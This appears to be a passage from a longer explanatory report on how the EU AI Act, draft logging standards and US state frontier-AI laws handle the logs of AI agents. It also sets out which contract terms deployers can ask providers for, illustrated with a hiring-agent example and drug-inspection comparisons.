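Regulators can't visit every site often. The European Medicines Agency's work plan starts with the need for enough trained inspectors. It also calls for inspectors to concentrate on the riskiest sites, rely more on other countries' inspections, and assess some factories remotely. Remote assessment saves travel, but the inspector sees mainly what the company sends or shows on camera, so the company could easily leave out unlisted samples in a refrigerator.

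Advance notice also weakens inspections. The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but it has generally given foreign ones notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. A factory could use that time to delete files, backdate records or coach its staff. The engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* removed their bypass pipe with much less warning. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, after trying them in India and China.

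The FDA is also testing more medicines already on sale, from both American and foreign factories, and using the results to decide which sites to inspect, according to GMP Publishing. When the agency picks tablets that are already on sale, the company cannot prepare special ones for the test. However, a good tablet does not prove that the company's records are honest. The refrigerated samples that Ranbaxy rechecked had all passed, but every report on them had a false date.

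## What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Drug regulators specify who may change a laboratory's records and what the audit trail must show. The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is much less detailed about the logs of AI systems. Its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and they do not start until December 2027.

### Which agents the duties cover, and from when

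The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product that already needs outside approval under EU law, such as a medical device, or is a safety component of one. The second is when its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and legal research for judges. An agent that summarises case documents for a law firm is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that assists courts, not lawyers. The Act would then not require anyone to log what the agent does.

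Annex III has exceptions, which appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk. An agent that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that scores applicants probably would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it.

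Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk. If the provider sells the agent for general office work and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer counts as the provider under Article 25. The employer must then ensure that the system can log what the Act requires, even though another company wrote the harness.

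The original provider must normally help by sharing documentation, disclosing known faults and giving technical access. This duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for the log, with no right under this rule to the provider's help.

The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components.

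A system already on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers often replace models and rewrite harnesses, so many agents may lose this exemption quickly. However, the regulation does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

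### What the logs must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the central provision. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Its logging must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
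- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For other agents, the provider initially decides which events are relevant.

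Article 12 requires that systems be able to keep logs, but no provision expressly requires anyone to keep logging switched on. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system according to them. If the instructions tell the deployer to turn logging on, leaving it off would probably breach Article 26. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

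### Who keeps the log

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with their financial records. Providers and deployers have these duties only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

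The Act does not define control. A provider surely controls a log on its own servers, and a deployer controls a copy it has exported. It is less clear who controls a log that the deployer could download but has not. A regulator might treat the ability to download the log as control, or might decide that whoever can delete the original controls it.

It is safer for a deployer to download the log. OpenAI, for example, lets customers fetch most logs for only 30 days. A provider with that policy could comply with Article 19 by keeping its own copy for six months, but a customer that had downloaded nothing would have no log after the first month.

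Some logs might fall outside both the provider's and the deployer's duty to keep them. Suppose a recruitment-software company builds its product on an agent that another company hosts. The recruitment company is the provider under the Act, but the host has the log. If the Act is read literally, neither the provider nor the deployer has to keep the log, because neither controls it. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

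### A hiring agent on the provider's servers

Suppose that a retailer uses an agent to choose people for interview, and that the agent's provider sells it for this purpose and hosts everything. The agent reads 200 applications, looks some applicants up on the web, scores them all and emails 20 invitations through the retailer's mail system. If the high-risk rules already applied, the duties would divide as follows:

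| Task | Provider | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Building the log | Makes the agent able to record relevant events | None |
| Explaining the log | Describes how to collect and interpret it | Follows the instructions |
| Keeping the original | At least six months | None, unless the retailer also controls it |
| Keeping an exported copy | None | At least six months |
| Watching for problems | Monitors the agent's performance across customers | Monitors its own use, and suspends the agent if it may pose a risk |
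| Helping authorities | Gives access to logs it controls | Cooperates with the investigation |

An applicant rejected in March might complain in November. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain decisions based on a high-risk system significantly affect them. The retailer therefore has to explain the agent's role in the decision, but the provider may have deleted the log in September, after the six-month minimum. The retailer could argue that a hiring log needs to be kept longer, but the log would already be gone.

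Even with the full log, the retailer could not confirm what the agent had read about the applicant on the web, because the search ran in the provider's sandbox. The retailer's own mail records would show the 20 invitations but nothing about the 180 people who received none. Even if the instructions explain how to download the log, the download might omit entries the provider holds, and the Act gives deployers no general right to demand them.

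Many deployers may not expect to need their own evidence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares companies for the Act describes a common belief that such evidence is "the vendor's job". The article predates the new deadlines, but deployers' duties under Article 26 are much the same as before.

### Does the Act imply more than it states?

The articles on logging do not mention digital signatures, independent records or tests of completeness, and they do not prescribe a format. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, so no outsider has to check the log at that stage.

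*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that the Act's purpose implies stronger requirements. Its author develops an open tool for signing agents' records, and so has an interest in this reading. According to the post, people usually need a log when they already doubt the company that wrote it, for instance in a dispute 18 months later, and a record that only that company can vouch for is then of little use. The author therefore wants a signed receipt for each action, sequence numbers that reveal missing records, and a checking program that shares no code with the program that made the receipts.

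Article 12 partly supports this view, because it requires logging to provide "traceability", and a log that the provider can quietly rewrite provides little of it. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, also recommends that records be "accurate and complete, without unauthorized changes". But the guide is not binding, and it recommends ordinary measures such as access controls and backup servers. In two of its examples, a biometric attendance system and an insulin pump, it suggests making the system's developers responsible for the record's accuracy. In another, it suggests that someone outside the development team capture the records, but that person could still work for the provider.

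There are good arguments against interpreting the Act as requiring signed logs. The legislators specified exactly what biometric logs must contain, so they could have required signatures too. The three purposes in Article 12 concern monitoring and risk, not proof in a dispute, and logs only have to provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The Act deals with distrust mainly by letting authorities inspect companies and fine them. A provider facing a fine could fairly object that the Act does not explicitly require it to sign its logs. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

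The Act seems less likely to require signatures and independent records than completeness, because logging must be able to capture the relevant events. A hiring agent that could not record the applications it rejected would probably breach Article 12, since nobody could use its log to look for discrimination. The Act gives deployers some protection when a whole category of events is missing, but much less when a single entry is missing. The post's sequence numbers would not help with an action that never received a number.

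### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards may fill in some of this detail. Under Article 40, once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

Two standards deal with logging, and neither was finished in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that the first had reached its final draft and the second had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first deadline.

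The free summaries of ISO/IEC 24970 give little detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. An information model usually defines what an entry contains and how entries relate to each other, so the standard may supply some of the common structure that the Act lacks. The summary does not mention signatures, outside copies or completeness tests, but it is only one paragraph long and could easily omit them. A deployer that wants to check can buy the December 2025 draft through *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

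Even with a good logging standard, a deployer might not know how to check a provider's promise. Zhao and colleagues found that the draft standards they could read describe what a system should record or enable, but not which records would show whether a given claim is true.

### What authorities can demand

Authorities have much stronger rights to the logs than deployers do. Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority access to the logs under the provider's control when the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who must also be able to supply the logs.

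The 2026 regulation also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems in which the same company developed both the model and the product built on it. A hiring agent that OpenAI built on its own model would fall under the AI Office, while a recruitment company's agent built on OpenAI's model would normally fall under a national authority. National authorities still supervise the deployers, so two authorities may each hold part of the evidence about one incident.

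According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the AI Office can:

- order a company to give access to its systems and explain them
- order it to retain data and documents
- enter its premises in the EU, copy records and question staff
- appoint independent experts and auditors

Inspectors could use these powers to compare the log with the provider's internal records, which could reveal far more than the log alone. Dinesh Thakur's team made a similar comparison between Ranbaxy's drug filings and the underlying data.

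Under Article 99(5), a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99(4), a company that fails to keep the required logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fines are €100 million and €300 million respectively. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower amount in each case.

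A provider with no log to show might therefore risk a smaller fine by inventing one than by admitting it has none. However, these are only maximum fines, and a provider caught inventing a log could face both. Chinese power plants once had a similar incentive to falsify their data.

These fines protect the authority, so a provider that gave the retailer a false log but told the authority the truth would not have breached Article 99(5). The retailer could complain to an authority to prompt an investigation. But the AI Office may use what it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act, so the retailer could not count on receiving the log for its own dispute.

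The AI Office also has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the provider may delete the log after six months. An order to retain data can prevent this only if it arrives before the log is deleted. Article 26 requires a deployer to report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities, so it would be sensible for the deployer to export the log immediately and use its report to ask the provider to preserve the original.

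### American state laws on the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

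None of these duties gives a customer a right to an agent's log. An incident report goes to the state and describes what the developer has found. An audit might uncover poor logging if the developer's framework depends on logs, but a law firm would not learn from the audit whether its own agent's log was missing an email.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or their management of those risks. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can sue over false statements under the RAISE Act, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the act.

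California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about logging could fall under the law if the developer had promised in its framework to record its agents' actions and then lied about doing so. An ordinary false entry in a customer's log almost certainly would not, so the customer would have to rely on its contract or on general law against fraud and deceptive business practices.

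### Contract terms where the law is silent

A deployer can ask for much of what these laws leave out:

| Subject | Term to ask for | What the AI Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of the actions the log must contain, the details of each, and notice before the list changes | Which events are relevant |
| Gaps | Prompt notice of any fault that lost or altered entries, with the dates and sessions affected | No specific duty to tell deployers about missing entries |
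| Export | Automatic delivery in a documented format, with a signed count of entries | No format and no general right to the whole log |
| Retention | Storage for as long as someone could bring a claim, and a freeze on deletion when the deployer asks | Six months may be enough |
| Audit | A reviewer whom the deployer chooses, with permission to test the log against known actions | No audit right for deployers |

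The wording of the first term matters most, because a promise to "keep complete logs" is too vague to enforce. The provider could promise to record the time, recipient, attachment fingerprint and approval of every email its agent sends. Each month, the two sides would compare the log with the deployer's mail gateway records to check whether the provider had kept its promise. Any email without a matching entry would count as missing from the log unless the provider could show that something other than the agent had sent it.

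The notice term should cover faults that the provider has already repaired, like the one in Microsoft's Copilot. The export and retention terms should continue for a period after the contract ends, since the contract may end because of a dispute.

Keeping logs longer can conflict with data-protection law, particularly when they contain details of job applicants or patients. The deployer therefore needs a reason for the period it chooses, such as the time limit for discrimination claims. It could also keep the full text for a shorter time than the list of actions.

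The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These could help an employer that has become a provider by using a general-purpose agent for hiring, though they would not be written for ordinary deployers. A small deployer that cannot negotiate can still ask several providers for written answers on these five points before it buys. If an answer proves false, the deployer may have a claim even if the standard contract did not mention logs.
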